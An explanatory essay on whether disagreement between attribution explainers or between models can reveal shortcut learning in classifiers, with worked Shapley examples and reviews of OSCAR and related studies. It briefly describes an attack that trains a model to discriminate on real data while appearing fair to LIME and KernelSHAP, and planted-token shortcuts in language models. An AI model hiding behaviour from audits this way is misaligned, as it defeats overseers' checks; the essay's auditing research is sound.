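The engineer can't simply train 19 models on her own data either, because they would probably learn the same shortcut and make its effect look ordinary. Models trained at another hospital might not rely on the tag, but the features in that hospital's data may be correlated differently, which could change how much the explainers disagree even if every model is normal.

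## When does disagreement say something about the model?

Without a set of normal models, the engineer can't tell whether two explainers disagree unusually strongly about her model. She could instead work out what each explainer computes and what a difference between the two results would mean. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes the rule that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. The path is the route along which integrated gradients averages the gradient. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method such as LIME tries. Under this rule, if these choices differ, the disagreement reflects the choices and not the model.

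This is a sensible warning against treating a mismatch between, for example, a plain gradient and KernelSHAP as evidence about the model. It is less useful for finding shortcuts, because methods that share every choice will rarely disagree.

### Methods that share their choices

KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs on masked inputs. If it uses every possible mask, it gives the exact Shapley values for the same value function, so KernelSHAP and direct Shapley computation can't disagree about any model, with or without a shortcut. Similarly, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, reduces to Gradient×Input in some simple networks.

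The remaining disagreement is mostly approximation error. Twenty features already have about a million possible masks, so KernelSHAP normally uses a sample of them, and two runs can give different results. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output score in terms of the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's error against a run that uses more computation. A difference counts as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

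Even a substantive disagreement may be harmless, because the rule's list omits how a method divides the credit. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. The Banzhaf value, an alternative from game theory, averages it over all combinations of the other features, weighted equally. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, Shapley gives each feature ⅓ and Banzhaf gives each ¼. The two can differ only if at least three features interact, since they divide the credit for single features and pairs in the same way. The engineer could therefore infer from a difference that her model contains such an interaction, but the interaction is not itself a shortcut.

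### Changing one choice on purpose

The other half of the rule is too strong, because disagreement under different choices can reflect the model as well as the choices. In the earlier example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), changing only the baseline for x₁ from 0 to 1 raises x₂'s credit from ½ to 1. In the model f = x₁ + x₂, the same change leaves x₂'s credit at 1. A shift in x₂'s credit when only x₁'s baseline changes therefore shows that x₂'s effect on the output depends on x₁.

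A comparison of the plain gradient with integrated gradients can be informative too. Sarpong and Commey give the example

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output rises quickly and then levels off, so the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Integrated gradients averages over the whole rise and gives the feature 0.993, which is the full change in output. The mismatch shows that the model's response has levelled off.

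This could happen with a shortcut, such as a hospital tag that makes a model almost certain of its prediction. Slightly brightening or darkening the tag then hardly changes the output, so the plain gradient may be small there even though integrated gradients highlights the tag. But a lesion that makes the model almost certain would produce the same mismatch. The disagreement tells the engineer how the model responds to the feature, but the engineer still has to decide whether the feature is legitimate.

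### Two meanings of "absent"

The choice most closely connected with spurious correlations is the value function. Let S be the set of features that are present, with values x_S. The *interventional* value function draws the absent features from the whole dataset, whatever the present ones are:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn independently of x_S

The *conditional* value function draws them only from cases that match the present features:

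v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the two produce the same results when features are uncorrelated. A difference between them might therefore seem a promising sign of a spurious correlation.

But in the lesion and tag example, such a gap was just as large for a normal model as for a spurious one. Another example of our own, with Shapley values, shows what else can go wrong. Let x₁ be a sound feature and x₂ a spurious one, each following a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9. The input is (1, 1), and the shortcut model outputs f = x₂. With two features, the Shapley value of x₂ is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds after x₁:

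φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

With no features present, both value functions give the average output, 0. With x₂ or both features present, both give 1. They differ only when x₁ alone is present. The interventional value is the overall average of x₂, which is 0, while the conditional value is the average of x₂ among cases where x₁ = 1, which is 0.9. So the interventional φ₂ is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and the conditional φ₂ is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55. The remaining credit goes to x₁. The last column below adds up the differences for both features.

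| Model | Interventional (x₁, x₂) | Conditional (x₁, x₂) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, f = x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.9 |
| Sound, f = x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.9 |
| Mixed, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The gap is identical for the shortcut model and the sound one, and it disappears for a model that gets half of its output from the shortcut. If w is the weight on the spurious feature and 1 − w the weight on the sound one, then at this input

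gap = correlation × |1 − 2w|

A nonzero gap therefore means that the inputs are correlated and the model weights them unequally. The gap doesn't identify which input has the larger weight, because weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the shortcut both give a gap of 0.45. The mixed model is also a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two value functions give different Shapley values whenever features are dependent.

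The input (1, 1) is a special case, but the gap is also misleading when averaged over the whole dataset. The average gap is 0.72 for both the shortcut model and the sound model, and 0.16 for the mixed model, which relies partly on the shortcut. An engineer who treated a large gap as a warning would flag the sound model and pass the mixed one.

The interventional values already show which feature each model uses, so she learns nothing more about the model by comparing them with a second set of values. She could also identify the feature by plotting the gap against each feature over many inputs, because the gap follows the feature that the model ignores. It equals 0.9 × |x₁| for the shortcut model and 0.9 × |x₂| for the sound model.

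Researchers disagree about which value function to prefer. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that ignores one of two correlated features, and argues that conditional values can mislead because they credit the ignored feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) sees some benefit in spreading credit this way, because it can reveal hidden dependencies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) says it may also help diagnose a model that uses an undesirable proxy, as in redlining, where neighbourhood stands in for race.

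Interventional values are better for checking whether a model relies on the hospital tag, because that is a question about the model. Conditional values barely separate the two pure models above. They give the spurious feature 0.55 in the model that uses it and 0.45 in the one that doesn't, and the difference shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. Conditional values would help show whether the model's output carries information about the hospital, even if the model never uses the tag. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two approaches to separate what the model does with a feature from what the feature's dependence on others contributes. For the sound model above, this decomposition would attribute all of x₂'s 0.45 to dependence.

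Interventional values, however, rely on unrealistic inputs. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ is drawn from the whole dataset, x₂ is negative half of the time, compared with about 2% of the time among real cases with x₁ = 1. This doesn't matter for a simple formula, but a neural network may behave oddly on combinations it has hardly seen. Conditional values avoid such inputs, but they require a model of how the features are related. Such a model is difficult to build for X-rays, and mistakes in it would add to the gap.

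### Why agreement does not clear a model

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes that an explanation counts as robust only if different methods with the same goal produce it, because methods prone to different kinds of error are unlikely to make the same mistake. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, likewise treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness and disagreement as a reason to investigate.

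Robustness in this sense concerns the explanation. If all the explainers correctly highlight the tag, they agree even though the model relies on a shortcut. The engineer will discover the shortcut only if she looks at what they highlight and finds it odd. A tool that sent her only the predictions on which the explainers disagree would hide the clearest evidence of the shortcut.

The argument also requires the methods' errors to be independent, and often they aren't. Both LIME and KernelSHAP query a model with artificial inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this by training a model to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs, so that neither explainer reveals the discrimination. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that training can also produce agreement directly.

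Explainers can share an error even without any deception. In the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues, which used 9,600 pictures and 25 models for each training condition, all five methods highlighted the watermark even for models trained without it. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area. Whether the watermark had been informative or noise in training explained at most 3%.

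Clark and colleagues attribute this to *salience*, meaning that bright or sharply outlined parts of a picture are marked as important regardless of what the model has learned. But some of the highlighting may have been accurate. Models trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark slightly affected their output. Models trained with the watermark on half of each class may have used it to correct for the brightening it caused. Neither effect is a shortcut, so an engineer would still be wrong to take the highlighted watermark as proof of one.

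A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In one condition, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Models trained on these had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when darkening and brightening were equally common in both classes, so they relied on lightness. The researchers then measured how much of the total importance fell on the lightness channel. For four of the five methods, brightening a picture raised this share and darkening lowered it, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

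Deconvolution, an older gradient-based method, was the exception. It gave slightly more importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for models that had learned the shortcut. A good explainer should do this, since both changes were equally informative. An engineer who trusted the majority would have discarded the one method that responded to the shortcut. She couldn't have used the disagreement as a warning either, because Deconvolution also differed from the other methods on normal models.

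The most direct evidence against taking agreement or disagreement at face value comes from Clark and colleagues, who repeated their watermark experiment with the brightness scale reversed. The original scale ran from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), so after the reversal the brightest pixels had the lowest values, but the pictures looked the same. The classifiers performed about as well as before. With the original scale, all five methods had given the watermarked area more importance when the watermark was present. With the reversed scale, Deconvolution and one variant of LRP still did, while Gradient SHAP and another variant of LRP gave it less. Integrated gradients gave it less for two of the three groups of models and showed no clear change for the third.

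For integrated gradients, the likely reason is that each pixel's score depends on its distance from the baseline. If the baseline is 0, a bright pixel is far from it under the usual coding and close to it under the reversed one. So five methods that had agreed began to disagree because of how the numbers encoded brightness. This supports Sarpong and Commey's warning that the engineer has to know the baseline before she can interpret the mismatch.

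### Choosing between explainers that disagree

If two explainers disagree, the engineer might test which one describes her model better. A common test deletes the features that an explainer ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. But *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that deleting random features often lowered the prediction as much or more. In one example, a model was 100% confident that a piece of code was vulnerable. Deleting the top 20% of words according to the plain gradient or integrated gradients lowered its confidence by 72 percentage points, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88. The test probably fails because deletion makes inputs too unlike the training data. On a collection of small photographs, a detector of unusual inputs flagged 10% of the original test pictures and 64% of those with deleted features.

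He and colleagues therefore developed three *trend tests*, which check whether an explainer's output changes in step with something known about the model. For two of them, they planted a white square that made the model predict a chosen label:

- **Evolving model with a planted cue.** They continued training a clean model on data that included pictures with the square, and saved checkpoints. As the model becomes more likely to predict the chosen label, the square should take up more of the explainer's top-ranked pixels.
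- **Partial cue.** They kept the final model and showed it between 10% and 100% of the square. The more of the square is visible, the more of it the explainer should highlight.
- **Evolving model without a planted cue.** As training progresses and the model's error settles down, the explanations should settle down too.

Each score is the correlation between the two trends. In the published examples, the plain gradient scored 0.979 on the first test but −0.880 on the partial-cue test, where it marked less of the square as the model became more certain. This could happen if the model's response levels off. On the small photographs, integrated gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests, while occlusion and a smoothed version of integrated gradients each averaged 0.71.

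Given Clark and colleagues' results, the test with the evolving model and the planted cue has an advantage. The square is equally bright at every checkpoint, so an explainer that reacts only to brightness would show no trend. The partial-cue test lacks this safeguard because the cue's visibility and the model's reliance on it increase together, so even an edge detector might score well. The test without a planted cue can't identify a shortcut, since explanations can converge on a hospital tag just as they can on a lesion.

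To see whether trend tests help with debugging, He and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in bedrooms. The network classified 96.65% of such pictures correctly, and 90.10% of backgrounds without an object, but only 58.45% of objects without a background. The smoothed version of integrated gradients scored better on the trend tests than the original. Its heatmaps also matched a mask of the background much better, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.81 compared with 0.25.

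The mask may exaggerate this difference, because only background pixels count as correct. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's predictions matched the background in 64.55% of pictures, which means that they matched the object in over a third. (The researchers appear to have labelled the swapped pictures by background. If they labelled them by object, the shares are reversed, and the object mattered even more.) The original integrated gradients highlighted both the sky and the aeroplane, which may accurately reflect what the network used. He and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have used both, but assume that the top 10% of pixels should lie mainly in the background.

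The experiment had no normal model for comparison, and the researchers already knew the cue. Its results suggest that trend tests can help someone choose an explainer, but not that a disagreement would have alerted anyone to the background cue. An engineer could run the tests on a copy of her own model with a planted cue, but the resulting ranking of explainers would apply to that cue, not necessarily to others. He et al. recommend cues with a constant position, size and pattern, and an explainer that reliably follows a white square may still miss a blur.

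*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut in a similar spirit. It trains models with a planted cue in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the data, and examines how much importance an explainer gives to real concepts. To measure reliance on the cue, it takes a model's accuracy on clean pictures and subtracts its accuracy on pictures that carry the cue as often as the training data did. This difference falls as the model comes to rely on the cue, and the importance of real concepts should fall with it. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one image collection and 0.82 on another, which suggests that the explainer followed the growing reliance on the shortcut. (One passage in the paper instead describes a correlation with clean accuracy at four cue rates, but a positive value would be the desired result there too.)

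### Has anyone tested disagreement as a detector?

Searches of arXiv and the web found no study that validates disagreement between explainers of a single model as a shortcut detector and reports its false-alarm rate. They didn't cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, so such a study may exist in medical imaging.

The nearest use is in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smears that sorts detections by whether Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP agree. The average overlap between two methods' highlighted areas was 0.58. In one disputed detection, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the picture, LIME highlighted the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores widely. Disagreement like this might help someone find a shortcut the model has learned. But one picture isn't enough to establish that the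 model relied on the stain, or how often the three methods disagree when the model is sound.

A convincing test would have to meet these conditions:

1. **Known models of both kinds.** Researchers should plant a cue and confirm by adding and removing it which models rely on it. The normal models should have seen the cue equally often in every class. Otherwise, the explainers might disagree merely because the cue is unfamiliar.
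2. **Partial reliance.** The test should include models that combine the cue with sound features, since these had the smallest gap in the worked example.
3. **Fixed choices.** The researchers should choose the explainers, baselines, value functions, measure of disagreement and alarm threshold before they see the test models. They should also run each explainer twice, to find out how much disagreement comes from sampling.
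4. **Ordinary inputs.** The cue should appear in the inspected pictures as often as it would in practice. If the researchers select pictures that contain it, they are testing a known shortcut.
5. **New cues.** A threshold tuned on tags should face stripes, blurs and, if possible, cues that arose naturally. Sarpong and Commey make a related point about planted shortcuts in text: the planted task has to match the fault that the user wants to find.
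6. **Enough models.** The false-alarm rate is the share of normal models that trigger an alarm, so thousands of heatmaps from one network count as a single case. Even if none of 20 normal models triggered an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
7. **A simpler rival.** The researchers should check whether disagreement finds shortcuts that someone would miss by looking at each explainer's output separately. In the worked example, the interventional values alone did better than the gap.

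The result would apply only to similar models and the same explainers. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites evidence that the ranking of eight attribution methods changes markedly with the architecture, the dataset and the evaluation method. A threshold that works for one network on hand X-rays would therefore need to be tested again for another network.

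## Does comparing several models work better than comparing several explainers?

Comparing models can work better if someone already suspects an attribute and the dataset records it. When two explainers disagree about one model, the engineer has no standard for how much disagreement is normal. A second model can provide that standard if she controls how it is trained. Achara and colleagues introduced the most detailed method of this kind, OSCAR, in December 2025. Like the EDS, OSCAR compares models, but it audits one particular model and needs only two others for comparison.

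The choice of those two models matters a lot, because accurate models often have different explanations for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

### How OSCAR compares three models

OSCAR tests whether a model relies on cues linked to a *sensitive attribute*, such as sex or race. It has six steps:

1. **Train two more models.** The *baseline* predicts the same label as the tested model, but learns from data in which the label is about equally common for both values of the attribute. The *attribute predictor* uses the same balanced pictures to predict the attribute.
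2. **Compute heatmaps** from all three models for every picture in a separate test set.
3. **Divide the pictures into regions** and average each heatmap within each region. The regions can be grid squares, patches that follow edges or, for brain scans, anatomical areas.
4. **Rank the regions** in each picture, with 1 as the most important. Ranks make heatmaps with different scales comparable.
5. **Take each region's median rank** over the test set. If the jaw ranks 1st, 2nd and 9th in three pictures, its median rank is 2. Each model now has a single list of ranks.
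6. **Correlate the lists** and map how much each region contributes to the result.

The pictures have to be roughly aligned, so that a region shows the same part of the face or body each time.

The *pairwise correlation* compares the tested model's list directly with the attribute predictor's. It can be high even when there is no problem, for example because every model ignores the background. The *partial correlation* uses linear regression to remove from both lists what the baseline's list can predict, then correlates the remainders. The *deviation-based correlation* removes the baseline's influence only from the tested model's list.

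Here is an invented example with five regions, where the tested model predicts hair colour and the suspected attribute is gender:

| Region | Baseline | Attribute predictor | Tested model | Share of partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| Jaw | 2 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Mouth | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| Eyes | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0% |
| Background | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9% |

The tested model's ranks have a correlation of 0.7 with both the baseline's and the attribute predictor's, so the pairwise values don't favour either. The baseline and the attribute predictor have a correlation of 0. If T, A and B stand for the tested model, the attribute predictor and the baseline, the partial correlation is

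(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)) = 0.7 / √(1 − 0.49) = 0.98

The deviation-based correlation is also 0.98, because the baseline can't predict any of the attribute predictor's list here.

The last column comes from multiplying the two remainders in each region. Hair has the largest share, although both models give it less importance than the baseline would predict. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, a follow-up to OSCAR, that two below-baseline values can produce a positive contribution. The tested model may therefore give a highlighted region less importance than expected, and the engineer has to check the ranks to see whether it does.

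The partial correlation also doesn't measure how much the tested model differs from the baseline. Suppose another model had the baseline's ranks with only the hair and jaw swapped. Its correlation with the baseline would be 0.9, but its partial correlation with the attribute predictor would still be 0.92. A real grid has many more regions, so one swap matters much less, but even a small difference from the baseline can produce a high partial correlation if it is in the attribute predictor's direction.

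### What OSCAR found in faces, chests and brains

Achara and colleagues created strong associations between the label and sex in three datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they trained the tested model on 10,000 pictures in which nearly all blond people were women and nearly all others were men. The exceptions were 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. They did the same with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and sex in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. For Alzheimer's disease, they used brain scans from the ADNI study, where only 29 of the 1,347 training scans were exceptions to the association with sex.

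These were the partial correlations, with ranges across the ways of dividing the pictures:

| Dataset and attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| ADNI, sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

The partial correlation also fell as the association weakened. The researchers raised the share of exceptions in the training data to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and as the partial correlation fell, *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of label and attribute, rose. For CheXpert, the pairwise correlation hardly changed, so comparing the tested model only with the attribute predictor would not have revealed the trend.

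Another common check, training a simple classifier to read the attribute from a network's internal features, was much less informative. For the ResNet50 models trained on CelebA, the classifier's AUC was 0.982 for the model trained on the most skewed data and 0.972 for the balanced baseline. Both networks represented gender, but a network can represent an attribute without relying on it.

Retraining each model from 100 different random starting values made little difference on CelebA. The pairwise and partial correlations remained highly stable for both networks, while the deviation-based correlation varied somewhat more. Stability also depended on the explainer, with LRP giving steadier results than Grad-CAM for VGG16 and less steady results for MobileNetV3.

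This stability does not show what value to expect from a normal model. On CelebA, the partial correlation became negative as the association weakened, so zero isn't necessarily the normal value. A direct test would be to repeatedly train a second balanced model from a new starting value, treat it as the tested model and record the partial correlation. The paper reports no such test. It uses a permutation test, which checks whether the correlation is higher than it would be if the regions were shuffled. But the final layer of a ResNet50 has only 7 × 7 positions for pictures of this size, so the 256 regions in a 16 × 16 grid are based on 49 values. Neighbouring regions are therefore similar, and shuffling removes that similarity, so the test probably exaggerates the significance.

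Achara and colleagues interpret the negative values for CelebA as a sign of *localised* gender cues, since a model that stops using them will consistently rank certain parts of the face lower. For CheXpert, the correlation mostly fell towards zero, which they take as a sign of *diffuse* cues, such as the shadow of breast tissue. The maps fit this interpretation, because with the strongest association, the CelebA maps highlighted the lower face and the CheXpert maps were spread out. But the InceptionV3 map for CheXpert suggested a more localised cue in one corner, and that network's correlation became slightly negative at 40% exceptions. The pattern may therefore depend on the network as well as the cue, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot be certain the X-ray cues are diffuse.

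*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the method, which subtracted the baseline's ranks from both the tested model's and the attribute predictor's, then correlated the differences. For two sets of brain scans skewed by sex and one skewed by race, the correlations were 0.85, 0.59 and 0.32 with a ResNet50, and 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08 with a SwinTransformer. Because both differences contain the same baseline, they would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the three sets of ranks were unrelated, provided they were equally spread out. When the researchers allowed for this with a permutation test, neither network's result for the second sex-skewed dataset was significant. OSCAR's regression removes this built-in correlation.

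### Using the map to change predictions

Correlations don't show that a model depends on the highlighted regions, so Achara and colleagues tried to improve the skewed models without retraining them. They subtracted a map of regions shared with the baseline from a map of regions shared with the attribute predictor, then used the resulting map to reweight positions in the network's final layer. They used four-fold cross-validation, tuning the strength of this change on three-quarters of the test pictures and measuring its effect on the rest. As a control, they shuffled the map's values ten different ways.

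Worst-group accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Dataset and network | Original | With the map | With shuffled maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 ± 19.8 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 ± 10.9 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 ± 15.0 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 ± 11.5 |

The first result is the best evidence that an OSCAR map can locate something the model uses. The other gain on CelebA is only about one standard deviation above the average for shuffled maps. In CheXpert, the map made little difference even though the partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, so a high correlation does not guarantee a useful map. Achara and colleagues suggest that the map made little difference because the fluid isn't always in the same place. They did not try the method on brain scans, which would have required fitting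 the map to each person's brain.

Because the weights combine two maps, the experiment also doesn't show whether the improvement on CelebA comes from giving more weight to the hair, less weight to the shortcut (the face), or both.

### The attribute needs a name and a label

OSCAR doesn't require anyone to see the cue, so the engineer with the knee X-rays could use the hospital as the attribute and find the tag without having noticed it. But she would have to suspect that the hospital matters and know which hospital each X-ray came from.

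She would also need enough exceptions to train a baseline. If every X-ray from one hospital showed arthritis, she couldn't balance the data without collecting more. Even CelebA had only 1,374 blond men for the baseline, compared with 2,500 pictures in each of the other groups. And if the balanced data still contain the shortcut, perhaps through a second cue that nobody has balanced, the baseline may learn it too. Regression would then remove the shortcut from the tested model's list, as if it were part of the normal task.

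Taking the median can hide a shortcut as well. If a tag appears in the corner of 40% of the X-rays, that corner could rank first in those images and last in the rest, so its median rank would be last. The follow-up study therefore keeps a separate map for each picture and groups similar maps. On five datasets, including skin lesions and tissue slides, Achara and colleagues found several recurring patterns per dataset, with different error rates. An engineer could inspect the groups with the most errors first, but would still need labels for the suspected attribute.

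### Accurate models with different explanations

OSCAR's result is meaningful only if the baseline differs from the tested model solely in its reliance on the attribute. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, shows that this may be difficult to achieve. A *hypothesis class* is the family of functions that a type of model can represent, such as decision trees or linear models. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression, which is a linear model, on 24 tabular datasets, then compared how the models ranked the features by Shapley values in cases where all five predicted the same label.

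The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear one. The difference, 0.261, is the *agreement gap*. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5, even though the models agreed on the prediction.

An interaction between features can produce such a gap. Suppose that three independent features are each equally often 1 and −1, and that the true score is

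2x₁x₂ + ½x₃

A large enough tree model can learn this, but the best linear model is ½x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), both scores are positive, so both models predict the same label. The Shapley values are (1, 1, ½) for the tree model and (0, 0, ½) for the linear one. The third feature is therefore the least important for the tree model but the only important one for the linear model.

Thackshanaramana presents a theorem that the gap persists however much data the models receive, provided that the true function contains at least one interaction. But the theorem assumes that the models make the same predictions on the whole dataset, and the models in this example disagree about half of the time. According to the proof, two tree models with the same predictions have the same Shapley values because these values depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. The same reasoning would apply to a tree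 model and a linear model with the same predictions, which contradicts the theorem. In practice, the gap can arise because models that predict the same label often have different underlying scores. Contrary to the theorem, the gap doesn't require an interaction either, because a tree model can represent a curve in a single feature, such as x₁², and a linear model can't.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because the study changed the explainer along with the model. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values from a tree's structure, for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. Some of the 0.261 gap may therefore come from disagreement between explainers, which can arise from different value functions. On five of the datasets, Thackshanaramana also used LIME for every model, and the gap was only 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear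 approximations, which is plausible, but using the same explainer for every model could also be part of the reason.

Thackshanaramana considers another experiment the central result. On identical training data, pairs of XGBoost models (a kind of tree model) with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. However, the study used default settings, under which XGBoost doesn't sample rows or columns at random. Changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. If so, the 1.000 doesn't show how much training variation matters.

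The results for neural networks suggest that the choice of model can matter a lot, even within one class. In a separate comparison, the average correlation was 0.827 between two linear models, 0.717 between two tree models, and 0.552 between two neural networks. The figure for neural networks is only slightly higher than the 0.509 to 0.525 for models from different classes.

These differences could easily mislead an audit. In census data on income, Thackshanaramana examined 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. The logistic regression's top features were education, sex and age, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. If an engineer used XGBoost as the reference, the logistic regression would appear to rely on sex in a way that XGBoost doesn't. But XGBoost may also rely on sex indirectly, because the relationship feature includes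 the categories "husband" and "wife".

The engineer should therefore train her baseline with the same architecture, starting parameters, preprocessing and amount of data as the tested model, as far as she can. This is difficult if a supplier built the model and hasn't disclosed how. She should also train several baselines, since a single neural network may have an unusual explanation by chance.

Thackshanaramana proposes using the average rank correlation among several models as a *reliability score* for each prediction. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. But models that share a shortcut might also agree closely, and the score would then mark the shortcut as reliable.

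### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An engineer who compares checkpoints of the same model doesn't have to choose another architecture. Dhayalkar ranked the tokens by absolute attribution and measured how much the ranking changed from one epoch to the next. This explanation drift is 0 if the ranking stays the same, 1 if the two rankings are unrelated and 2 if they are reversed. It does not depend on whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

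The Reasoning Stabilization Point, the epoch at which drift becomes low, was the same with or without a planted shortcut. Drift was also unlikely to reveal a shortcut in this experiment, because Dhayalkar measured it on validation texts that did not contain the planted tokens, as an engineer unaware of the shortcut might do. Even on texts with a planted token, rank correlation can miss growing reliance on it. If the token already ranks first, its share of the attribution could rise from 20% to 80% without any drift, as long as the other tokens keep their order.

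The planted tokens' share of the total attribution did reveal the shortcut. It was measured on a separate set of 200 training texts that contained those tokens, and it peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on clean texts still looked good.

Comparing models would have given a warning here. On a question-answering dataset, DistilBERT, one of the two language models, reached a peak accuracy on clean texts of 88.9% after ordinary training and 84.6% after training with the planted tokens. An engineer who saw only the second figure would have no reason to worry. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, the difference was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

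### Showing people a model that disagrees

Conflicting models can be useful even if nobody is looking for a shortcut. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, define a dissenting explanation as an explanation from a second model that predicts a different label. They asked people to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. One group saw only the model's prediction, a second also saw highlighted words that supported it, and a third saw both this explanation and one from a model that predicted the opposite.

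Among the 178 participants in the analysis, those who saw the dissenting explanation followed the model's wrong predictions less often than those who saw only the supporting one, but their accuracy was not significantly different. They also followed wrong predictions less often than a fourth group, who saw words for and against the prediction from a single model. This suggests that the second model's opposing conclusion had an effect beyond the extra information.

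Reingold and colleagues tested only this task and aimed to reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Their method can't serve as a shortcut detector, because two models that share a shortcut may well make the same prediction, leaving no dissenting explanation to show. When models disagree, the case may simply be difficult.

### What each comparison requires

| Comparison | Models needed | What the user must know | What can remain unknown |
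|---|---|---|---|
| Several explainers | The tested model | How each explainer works | The cue, but also whether a difference is due to one |
| EDS | Dozens of spurious and normal models | The cue, to train the spurious models | How the explanations differ |
| OSCAR | The tested model, a baseline and an attribute predictor | The suspected attribute, with labels | The cue's appearance and location |
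| Different model classes | Two or more accurate models | How the models differ | The cue, but also whether a difference is due to one |
| Explanation drift | Checkpoints of one model | Nothing about the cue | The cue, but also whether the model is learning it |
| Dissenting explanations | Two models with different predictions | Nothing about the cue | Which model is right, and why |

OSCAR is the best-supported comparison that doesn't require someone to know the cue itself. If the records include the hospital, scanner, ward and sex, the engineer can test each one without a reason to suspect it. She would have to train a new baseline and attribute predictor for each test, and allow for the greater chance of a false alarm when running several tests. Even then, OSCAR could easily miss a cue unrelated to anything in the records.

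## How can a warning be turned into a finding?

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models rely on a shortcut, and that an alarm based on conflicting explanations catches 80 of them. If the alarm also goes off for 40% of the other 900 models, it produces 360 false alarms, and 80 of the 440 alarms (18%) are correct. If it goes off for 5% of them instead, it produces 45 false alarms, and 64% of the alarms are correct. An engineer doesn't know which case she is in, because she has no measured false-alarm rate for disagreement between explainers.

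A warning therefore needs a second step. The effect of that step is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds after a test = odds before × (share of shortcuts caught / false-alarm rate)

Before the alarm, the odds of a shortcut are 1 to 9. With the 40% false-alarm rate, the alarm doubles them to 2 to 9. If a second test catches 90% of real shortcuts and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, a positive result multiplies the odds by 18, to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. This holds only if the second test doesn't repeat the errors of the first. Another heatmap method may well repeat them, so an experiment that changes the input is a better choice. But to run one, the engineer has to choose a specific cue to change.

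### Finding candidates without naming them first

She can start with everything either explanation highlights. If she suspects an attribute such as the hospital, OSCAR's region maps can help her decide where to look. Other methods produce candidates even if she doesn't suspect a particular attribute.

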